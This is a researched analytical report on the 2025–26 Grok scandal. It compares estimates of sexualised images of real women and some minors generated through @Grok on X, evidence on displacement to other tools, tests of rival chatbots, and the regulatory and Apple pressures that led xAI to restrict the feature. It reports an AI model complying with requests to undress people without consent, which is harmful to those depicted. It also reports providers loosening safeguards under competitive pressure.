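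*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, gives a lower estimate. Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, supplied the total of 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked some results by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

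*Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's (2026) report for AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified 53 percent as showing someone in minimal clothing, and 81 percent of those as showing women. Women in minimal clothing therefore appeared in 43 percent of all the images, close to the Times's 41 percent. The two teams used different models on mostly different days, so the agreement lends some support to both figures.

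Bouchaud did not estimate a total. About 2 percent of the images in the sample showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of these people were fully dressed. A manual check found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15 percent of the sample. CCDH's rate for sexualised images of children was more than three times as high, but CCDH covered a later period and used a wider definition. Nobody can reliably judge a teenager's age from a generated picture.

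The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed the @Grok account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day, evidently by mistake.

The Reuters count of 102 bikini requests in ten minutes was much smaller and probably the easiest to trust. Journalists reviewed public requests at midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January. Grok complied fully in 21 cases and partly in seven, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). Most of the targets were young women. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone who collected posts days later may have missed many of them.

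### Why the hourly rates differ

Three million images in 11 days is about 11,400 an hour, about 70% more than Oh's 6,700. Converting all the counts to hourly rates makes it easier to find out why the figures differ.

| Count | Period | Sexualised images per hour | All Grok images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 11,400 | 17,500 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 8,300 (women only) | 20,400 |
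| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | 6,700 | about 7,900 |
| Reuters | Ten minutes, 2 January | 168 (bikini edits only) | not counted |

Oh's figure for sexualised images is lower than CCDH's because she counted fewer images overall. CCDH's inclusion of swimwear doesn't explain the gap, since Oh classed a larger share of Grok's images as sexualised, 85 percent against CCDH's 65 percent. If Oh's 85 percent applies to the day she studied, she counted about 7,900 images of every kind an hour, less than half the rate in the other two totals.

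Oh may have picked a quieter day, but that wouldn't explain the figure from Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm that Firstpost cites. Peryton put the peak at nearly 200,000 image requests on 2 January. That is about 8,300 an hour, and less than half the Times's daily average for images. These counts can't be measuring the same thing. Perhaps one request often led to several images, or Peryton and Oh saw only part of what Grok posted.

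This disagreement matters less for the overall scale than it seems to. Oh's lower rate would still give almost 1.8 million images over 11 days. The Reuters number is a minimum for one kind of request. So is an estimate that Indicator quotes from Copyleaks, an AI detection company, of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the posts Copyleaks watched on 31 December.

All these counts leave out the often more explicit pictures that people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. They also don't give the number of victims. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that when she protested about pictures of her, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones. She alone could account for dozens of the images counted, and the total also includes pictures that men requested of themselves as a joke.

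### The claim of 84 times the leading deepfake sites

It is unclear whether Grok produced 84 times as many of these images as the five leading deepfake sites combined, as is often claimed. The ratio comes from dividing Oh's 6,700 by 79, but The Star reports only that the other top five sites "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour", which could be a figure for each site. Fortune (2026) uses much the same wording. TechSpot adds the word "combined", and heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* also treats the five sites as one total and rounds the ratio up to almost 100.

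If 79 an hour is the total for all five sites, Grok produced about 85 times as much. If it is the average per site, the five sites together produced 395 an hour, and Grok produced about 17 times as much. The original wording allows either reading, and the second seems at least as natural.

Seventeen times would still be a large difference, but outsiders can generally count only the pictures that a site displays, and a nudification site normally shows its pictures only to the customer. ISD estimated that 181 such sites had about 40 million visitors a month. If one visitor in ten made one picture a month, which is a pure guess, the sites would produce about 5,600 pictures an hour. That is not far below Oh's figure for Grok, and almost none of those pictures would appear in a count of public posts.

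Conger and colleagues' comparison has a similar limit. They note that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, far fewer than the number of images Grok posted in nine days. But a sexual video takes more work to make than a bikini edit and is often worse for the person in it. Both comparisons are good evidence that Grok dominated public posting, but not that it made more abusive pictures than all the private tools did.

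### Four steps in one

Fontana and colleagues divide the older way of producing such a picture into four steps. Someone could give up at any of them.

| Step | With a separate tool | With @Grok in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tool | Search for one that works, and often pay | Already on X, free within daily limits |
| Get a photograph | Find one, save it and upload it | Reply to the post that contains it |
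| Generate the picture | In private, on the tool's own site | In a public reply |
| Distribute it | Choose a channel and post it | The reply is already a post |

If half of the people who feel tempted dropped out at each of the four steps, only one in 16 would finish. Removing all four obstacles could therefore multiply the number of people who make such pictures by 16, even if nobody became more malicious. The real drop-out rates are unknown, and a determined abuser would hardly drop out at all, so merging the steps mainly adds people who were only mildly interested.

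Grok also made it easier than separate tools did to abuse people in public, where others could join in and mock the victim's protests. This can't happen on a private site. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and that in 97.5 percent of those replies the user was calling Grok under someone else's post. These figures include ordinary questions, but they show how normal it was to bring Grok into a stranger's conversation. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg, in an article republished by The Star, that two strangers had altered a photo of her and her boyfriend, and that the second went further than the first. Each could see what the other had got away with.

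The timing also suggests new abuse. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and 4.4 million in the nine days after. Even if every earlier image had been sexualised, the later period had about 1.5 million more sexualised images of women. Displacement could explain that increase only if a great many people had abandoned other tools within days, for no obvious reason.

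There is no sign that users left nudification sites for Grok. Ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. Between December and March, the largest site in ISD's survey had about 9 million visitors a month. The two surveys measured traffic differently, so comparing them can't show growth, but their figures are hard to reconcile with a mass departure to Grok.

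Some of the surge was a fad, however. People who joined in because Musk had made it a joke might have lost interest within a week even without new restrictions, and some of their pictures harmed nobody. Grok may also have supplied images to other platforms instead of replacing them. Ding and colleagues report that Telegram groups became communities for people who used Grok to make intimate images. Grok added to the abuse of at least one influencer, who said in a Bloomberg article republished by The Star that websites had finally begun to take down fake pictures of her when Grok started a new wave.

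### What happened when a deepfake site closed

Forums offer better evidence of displacement. Besides 4chan's request board, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* tracks two other forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. Cuevas and Ribeiro call them Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They treat the House vote on the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and the closure of MrDeepfakes a week later as one shock because the events were close together.

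The researchers compared each section devoted to sexual fakes with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the fakes section before the shock. Any gap that opened between the two afterwards was the estimated effect. To check whether the result could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure as though the shock had hit each of the other sections instead, and compared the sizes of the gaps.

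Activity did not fall. The deepfake section on Website A averaged 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than its synthetic control. The section for AI-generated images on Website B had 103 more posts and 11 more contributors. 4chan's request board had about 3,300 more posts a week, though the statistical evidence there is weaker. Cuevas and Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board and classed 86 percent as requests for sexual fakes. Most seemed to target private individuals, often girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

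It is less clear that the shock caused the increases. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British deadline on 16 March, but they can't separate the two. On Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" and "Celebrities", the tags most likely to involve real people, did not change significantly. The AI-generated section can include people who don't exist. AI tools also improved during 2025, which would have raised activity in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

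Users moving from MrDeepfakes probably explain only part of Website A's growth. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Website A's estimated gain was more than five times that. MrDeepfakes was presumably busier than its average near the end, but it would have to have been far busier for its former users to account for the whole gain.

### What this implies for restrictions on Grok

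The forum study is a good reason to expect that committed users, such as people who regularly trade pictures of classmates, would mostly switch to other tools if Grok refused their requests. They know where to find these tools, and they have moved before, when MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

The closure of MrDeepfakes is much weaker evidence about casual users. Only 1,880 people ever posted media on the site, according to figures that Cuevas and Ribeiro cite. Bouchaud's sample alone contained images made for more than four times as many people, though not all of them wanted sexual pictures. The closure also removed a place to share images but left people with the tools to make them, whereas a filter on Grok takes away the tool.

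Both types of user appear in the data that Fontana and colleagues collected in February and March. Their roughly 1,500 confirmed cases involved 839 users, most of whom appeared only once, but the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Those nine would probably find another tool without Grok, but it is much less likely that all the others would. Committed users were probably overrepresented in the data, because X had by then limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers.

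X's first restrictions on @Grok in January left out the Grok app and website, so these were the easiest substitutes. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10 percent by mid-January, but people may have made some of the missing pictures in the private app instead. Even that shift would reduce the harm somewhat, because the pictures would no longer appear automatically under the posts of the women they showed.

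Grok most likely added a lot of public abuse, mainly by drawing in people who would not have looked for a nudification site. It is much less certain how much it added to public and private abuse combined. The forum results are a poor argument for leaving Grok unrestricted, because if people move when one site closes, that is a reason to restrict several tools at once.

### Data that would settle it

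The company behind Grok could answer much of this from its own records, which should show how many images each account requested, by which route, and whether the user supplied a photograph. Comparing that photograph with the generated image, as Fontana and colleagues did, would separate altered pictures of real people from invented ones. Counting the distinct people in the pictures would also be more useful than counting images again.

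The company's records can't show what the same users did elsewhere, so researchers would need browsing data from volunteers for the weeks before 31 December and the weeks after the January restrictions. If most people who lost access to Grok's editing then visited nudification sites, displacement was high. Volunteers might be reluctant to share this part of their browsing, so the sample would have to be very large.

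AI Forensics records that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, which allows another test. Researchers could use the same synthetic-control method to compare visits to nudification sites from those countries with visits from their neighbours. If the blocks prevented 100,000 Grok pictures, for example, and other tools made 20,000 more than expected, displacement would be 20 percent. However, visits are only a rough measure of how many pictures were made, and some users would have got around the blocks.

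Outsiders have had trouble getting any of this data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching the problem. But the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok, so the records probably still exist. As of January, the order was due to expire at the end of 2026.

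## Is Grok an exception among large AI providers?

People who lost access to Grok's editing may be able to switch to another system, depending partly on how ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI handle the same photograph. If those systems refuse to edit it, Grok dropped a restriction that other large providers keep, and the problem lies mostly with xAI and its owner. Another possibility is that xAI moved first under pressures that every provider faces, and the others are following more slowly.

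If Grok is an exception, rival providers should refuse requests that it accepted, and should have kept refusing them after seeing its downloads jump. If xAI only relaxed its rules sooner than its rivals, their safeguards should also be failing or loosening, though perhaps in other areas.

### The same requests, put to several systems

In August 2024, soon after X gave Grok an image generator, the misinformation tracker NewsGuard asked Grok, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E for 20 false images each. Grok produced 16, Midjourney nine and DALL-E two. Midjourney's result was exactly halfway between the other two, so the providers seem to have differed by degree, rather than Grok being the sole exception. But the result is mostly of historical interest, because the test covered only misinformation and Grok was still using the model from Black Forest Labs.

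Reuters ran a more relevant test in early 2026, after X had announced its restrictions. Its journalists asked Grok for sexualised edits of people's photographs, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to The Independent. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change at the company or from randomness. With samples this small, a drop from 82 to 67 percent would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

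Reuters then gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. The journalists had not asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the rivals were refusing fairly mild requests.

This is the best evidence that Grok is an exception, but the prompts were easy cases because they stated that the woman had not agreed, which is the hardest thing for a system to detect. A model that refuses such a prompt may still comply when the user says nothing about consent, as most abusers presumably do. The sample may also be too small to rule out failures. If each rival received about 50 prompts and never failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, which would mean many pictures on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

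In June 2026, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok and made a smaller comparison by trying the offending prompts on other systems. IBTimes UK reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini rejected one and produced an image of a celebrity for another. A handful of prompts can't establish a failure rate, but the results suggest that Grok's rivals are not equally strict.

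Broader comparisons are scarce. A Canadian research group, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), says its audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI is the first to systematically test such consumer products against the categories of harm in a Canadian bill. The group did not test Grok, so the audit cannot be used to compare Grok with its rivals.

### ChatGPT and Gemini undressed people too

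In the week before the surge on X, WIRED reported that users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots were already doing much the same thing, turning photographs of fully clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, apparently without consent in most cases (*Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*). One Reddit user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for the sari to be replaced with a bikini, and someone did so. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes the thread, whose title called the process "so easy", as having become a hub for trading techniques.

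So the claim that the other large providers block this material is too strong. In December 2025, the safeguards on ChatGPT and Gemini evidently did not always stop ordinary users. The clean results in the Reuters test are consistent with this, because OpenAI and Google may have tightened their filters after the scandal broke, or the systems may have been more likely to refuse users who volunteered that nobody had consented.

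Nobody knows how many such pictures ChatGPT and Gemini made, because users received them privately. The lack of a high reported count for ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that it made few.

Grok's case is still clearly different. @Grok posted its pictures in public replies, which neither of the other chatbots did. Musk also joined in the trend, whereas OpenAI and Google seem to have treated such pictures as failures of their systems.

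### What the companies allow on paper

The companies' stated positions on sexualised images of real people are similar. Meta told Reuters it firmly opposed making or sharing non-consensual intimate imagery and that its AI tools would not comply with such requests. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring use, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply. SpaceXSI's current policy also forbids users from undressing real people, so the written rules alone give little reason to single Grok out.

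Grok's record of following its rules is worse. In January, X announced that it would block such pictures where they are illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues report that The Washington Post found users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app afterwards. Knobloch writes in *Media report* that The Verge found Grok still readily undressed men.

The rules differ more on fictional adults. Musk's standard allows partial nudity of imaginary people, and xAI built companions for explicit role-play. OpenAI still restricts erotic requests. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* similarly contrasts xAI, which promises answers to "almost any question", with rivals whose principles may put some topics off limits.

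Allowing adult fiction is defensible and harms few people directly. But it removes a margin of safety, because a provider that refuses all sexual images does not need to know whether the woman in a picture is real.

### OpenAI's plan for erotica

OpenAI came closest to following Grok into sexual content. In October 2025, about three months after xAI released Ani and the "spicy" setting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Altman insisted that the "adult mode" would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator, and the company planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot.

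OpenAI first delayed the launch of its NSFW chatbot. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported on 26 March that the plan was on hold indefinitely, after scrutiny from investors and from within the company. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot gives a different reason, that OpenAI was concentrating on other products, which is also how OpenAI explained closing its video app Sora. In September 2026 there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

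The episode supports the "first mover" reading less than it may seem to, because OpenAI was planning erotica for age-verified adults, not a tool that would let anyone edit a stranger's photograph. Launching the mode would have loosened a rule about fiction but not the rule that protects real people.

OpenAI's decision to drop the plan also supports the idea that large providers keep safeguards out of self-interest. The company had already announced the product, and a rival was selling something similar, but investors were apparently among those who had doubts. There are no reports that the Grok scandal changed anyone's mind, but OpenAI dropped the plan about ten weeks after the worst of it, and someone at the company probably brought it up.

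### How one company's laxity could spread

David Evan Harris, who left Meta's responsible AI work in 2023 and now teaches at Berkeley, thinks AI companies in general are loosening their rules. He told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies at first avoided letting users make realistic images of real people but are now removing those guardrails. He attributes this to their need to show that their user numbers are growing and that people will pay.

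This pressure affects some companies more than others. Grok stood out because its rivals refused to offer the same editing. If ChatGPT had offered it too, Grok would have lost that advantage, and OpenAI would have gained few users while taking on a much larger legal risk. The next provider to drop its filters is therefore more likely to be a struggling one, as xAI was, than OpenAI or Google.

Legal standards could also lead more providers to weaken their safeguards. If courts judge reasonable care by comparing firms, each large provider that weakens its safeguards makes it easier for the others to defend doing the same.

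The most explicit route is in writing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises safeguards that match the level. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, after rigorously confirming what happened. It accepts three conditions:

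- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

OpenAI announced the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and critics objected at once. Fortune (2025) reported the criticism and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

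The clause rests on the displacement argument, which has the same weakness here as it had for Grok, because a provider with a huge audience can still add a lot of risk. The first condition should catch that added risk if OpenAI applies it honestly.

The third condition is less reassuring because it ties the minimum to whatever the least careful developer does. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could lower its own minimum to slightly above the next company's without breaking its promises. The duty to acknowledge a change at least makes any such decline visible. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

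But a rival's lax approach can also influence OpenAI without an announcement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

The framework covers only severe harms in the three areas, not sexual images, so Grok's pictures could not have triggered the clause. OpenAI also would not need the clause to loosen its rules on erotica or photo editing, since it can change those rules as it likes.

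Some companies have made their safety promises depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. Anthropic now promises to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

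Rules on military use also loosened. The four companies had all banned it, but between 2024 and 2026 they all reversed their bans and sought defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. No source shows that xAI caused this change, but it does show that several large providers can drop a written rule within about two years.

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, whereas one that refuses to undress strangers in images loses a few users it may not want. That probably explains why the leading companies have backed away from promises to pause but mostly kept their limits on intimate imagery. Grok looks like an exception on sexualised pictures of real people, though Gemini's record is patchy. Even the companies with the best reputations are retreating from their promises about the most severe risks.

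### Restraint that cost something

A refusal is better evidence of a company's commitment when it costs the company money. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

OpenAI also accepted delays and extra computing for the sake of safety in 2026. By August it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it had just been through a security incident involving the model host Hugging Face. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The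 company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). In September it confirmed the Critical rating and required stronger safeguards for release (*Path to Astra*).

There are reasons for caution about this record. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework just as a model has reached its highest threshold, which invites suspicion because the framework is changing when it starts to constrain the company. However, the 2025 version already included a plan to update the framework before any model became Critical.

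OpenAI's work against child abuse is closer to the Grok case. In November 2026 it released a tool for detecting CSAM, along with practical resources for other developers, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The release probably cost OpenAI less than the pause did, but it weakens any argument by a smaller company that it can't afford to build a filter.

Outside the big American companies, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. The change cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering the data was a sensible choice for a model that anyone can download.

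The effect was modest, though. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a far better hacking tool. But it accepted a lower score even though developers compete on scores, and xAI made no comparable sacrifice with its image tools before the scandal.

### Independent ratings

Outside assessors agree that Grok is among the worst, but not that it is the only poor performer. Common Sense Media rated Grok an unacceptable risk for teenagers in January 2026. In October it gave the same rating to ChatGPT for Teens, which failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that guardrails OpenAI had said were included did not work as promised.

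The two products share a label but are not necessarily equally bad. Grok's website did not ask users their age, and its image generator made sexualised pictures even with Kids Mode on. OpenAI had at least built a separate product for teenagers. However, parents may be more careful with a chatbot advertised as rude than with one whose promised protections fail.

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July, covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. These are the overall grades and the two categories that matter most here:

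| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. For current harms, the reviewers cited the mass generation of CSAM and the use of Grok to undress people, including minors. Mistral also failed in that category, mostly because it did badly on safety benchmarks, so two companies can get the same F for very different conduct. Other large companies lost marks for harm to real people too. The reviewers criticised Meta over children's safety and its sexual companion chatbots, and OpenAI over a lawsuit in which a family alleges that the company removed safeguards over time.

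The overall grades are a poor measure of image filters, because most of the indicators cover other matters, such as whistleblowing and plans for far more powerful AI. The institute is also an advocacy group, and it had to rely heavily on what companies disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey, but xAI did not, which may have lowered its marks for openness.

Open-weight models also do badly as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst in a new tracker of leading models, which found wide differences between them. This makes xAI's position more unusual, because it is graded alongside companies that release their models for anyone to modify, even though it controls its own servers and could afford a safety team much larger than the two or three people it reportedly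 had for most of 2025.

xAI's D for safety frameworks was higher than the marks of the four companies that had published no framework. But the reviewers found that xAI had given nobody defined authority to act when a model crossed one of its thresholds, so they considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

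## What public reaction changed

In January 2026, the visible pressure to restrict Grok came from outside the company. xAI had backed down before, over violent pictures in 2024 and antisemitic posts in July 2025. This time it restricted Grok's image tools three times in about ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Events shortly before | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | @Grok makes and edits images only for paying subscribers | Ministers' condemnations and an EU order to preserve documents | The "Edit Image" button, the app and the website |
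| 14 January | @Grok stops editing real people into revealing clothing; X also blocks such pictures where they are illegal | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, new investigations in Britain and California | Most of what the app and website could do |
| By 19 March | Grok Imagine needs a subscription in the app and on the website | A class action on 16 March | Everything, for subscribers |

Users had complained publicly since June 2025, and X's own safety staff had reportedly warned management, so learning of the problem does not fully explain why the company acted. Americans also already strongly opposed making and sharing AI-generated intimate pictures of people without their consent, according to a 2024 survey that Fontana and colleagues cite.

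Victims' own reports seem to have achieved little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that many of the women targeted that winter said X never answered them. This fits an earlier experiment, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, in which researchers reported deepfakes to X either as non-consensual nudity or as breaches of copyright. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for copyright. The difference in January was that there were more pictures and more powerful people objected to them.

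### The limit to paying users

By Thursday 8 January, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had called the pictures "disgraceful" and was open to banning X. Regulators in India, Malaysia and France had begun inquiries, and that day the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok. Overnight, @Grok began telling most users that they needed a subscription to make or edit images.

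The timing suggests politicians had some effect. Newspapers had been covering the pictures for a week, and X's only public response until then, the warning to users on 3 January, had not changed the product. But a paywall would also have saved the company money, regardless of political pressure. @Grok had just made 4.4 million images in nine days, largely for free, and Musk wrote that month that heavy use was slowing Grok down and he was adding computers.

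X said that requiring payment would discourage anonymous abuse. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying someone afterwards does not change the model. Ashley St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified subscribers, and called the limit "a money grab". The British government called the limit "insulting" to victims. A spokesperson for the prime minister objected that X was now selling the ability to make unlawful images as "a premium service".

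These are good objections to the paywall as a safeguard, but it did reduce the harm. Conger and colleagues report that it significantly cut the number of images. This would make sense if most of the surge came from people who were only mildly interested, since a small payment deters many of them, but the paywall does much less to stop someone who already pays.

The limit was also incomplete. Bloomberg noted on 9 January that people could still make images in the standalone app without subscribing. Six days later The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images on X itself with the "Edit Image" button, although X had already said that only subscribers could create or edit images with Grok.

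### The national blocks and the ban of 14 January

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed on Sunday. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on Monday. California's attorney general opened another on Wednesday 14 January, and X announced its ban later that day.

So many events happened in five days that the dates alone can't show which of them mattered. The wording of X's announcement is more informative, because one rule applied worldwide and the other depended on local law. @Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X would also stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok, but only where such pictures are illegal.

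The local rule looks like a response to governments. If X had been responding to its users' disgust, it would have had little reason to treat a woman in Texas differently from a woman in London. X had presumably also told officials about the changes first, since Kapoor reports that the European Commission commented on X's "additional measures" before X published its statement.

Legal pressure doesn't fully explain the worldwide rule, since @Grok was also supposed to refuse such edits in places where they were probably legal. Some other pressure, or embarrassment, probably played a part.

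The Philippines announced its own block on 15 January, after the ban, so its block cannot have caused the ban. It does show that at least one government thought the ban was not enough. All three blocks were short:

- The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools.
- Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced further safety measures.
- Indonesia restored access on 1 February, 22 days after blocking it.

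RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the blocks as conditional and corrective. The authorities said they would restore access only once X and xAI had shown that they were complying with local law and had stronger preventive safeguards. According to ANTARA News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, however, the Indonesian ministry acted on a written statement of X's plans, which is weaker than a demonstration, and treated it as a basis for evaluation.

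X told the ministry that it had strengthened its technical safeguards, limited some features, tightened its internal policies and set up procedures for handling incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Much of this sounds like what X had already announced in January. The blocks may have hastened the worldwide ban, but it is hard to identify a safeguard that only Indonesians got. A government that restores access in return for a promise gives up most of its leverage before it learns whether the promise was kept.

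### Apple's private threat

The best evidence that a particular pressure changed Grok concerns a company, and it became public only months later. In early January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* reports that a coalition of 28 digital, women's and children's rights organisations made the same demand in mid-January.

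Apple and Google defend their control of app distribution partly by claiming, including in court, that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. Ignoring Grok would undermine that claim, the senators wrote in a letter quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. They also pointed out that both companies had shown they could act at short notice when they removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

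Apple kept X and Grok in its store but privately pressed their developers for changes, according to a letter it sent the senators on 30 January. NBC News obtained the letter, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* summarises it. Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines and asked their developers for a plan to moderate content. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then reviewed revised versions of both apps and decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It warned that it could remove Grok if there were no further changes. After more exchanges, it approved a later version.

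For the national blocks, it is clear only that a restriction came soon after a threat. Apple's letter, by contrast, describes a demand, an inadequate response, a more serious threat and then a product that Apple accepted. Apple's guidelines also prohibit "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content even when it is legal, which would help explain why part of the January ban went further than the law required.

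This account is less certain because Apple was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing, so it had a reason to make itself look firm. The Next Web also gives no dates for the individual submissions, which makes it difficult to tie a particular rejection to a particular restriction. The letter probably doesn't explain all of xAI's seemingly inconsistent changes in January, including the paywall and the geoblocking, although The Next Web thinks it does. Geoblocking by local law is an odd way to satisfy a store whose rule does not depend on local law.

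Apple's threat was serious because Grok was climbing the App Store rankings at the time. Removal would have stopped new users from downloading the app on iPhones, and in far more places than any single government could reach.

### The March limit on Grok Imagine

By 19 March, xAI had restricted Grok Imagine to subscribers in the app and on the website, which closed the free route that testers had used in January. There is little evidence of what prompted the change. Three teenagers in Tennessee had filed a class action on 16 March, but three days is very little time to decide on and carry out a pricing change. Free image and video generation is expensive to run, so xAI may have started charging for ordinary business reasons. The restriction may have reduced abuse even if neither the lawsuit nor public criticism prompted it.

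### Whether the limits held

AI Forensics found that pictures of people in minimal clothing fell from about half of @Grok's images to below 10 percent on 13 and 14 January. This is the only before-and-after comparison that uses the same measure for both periods.

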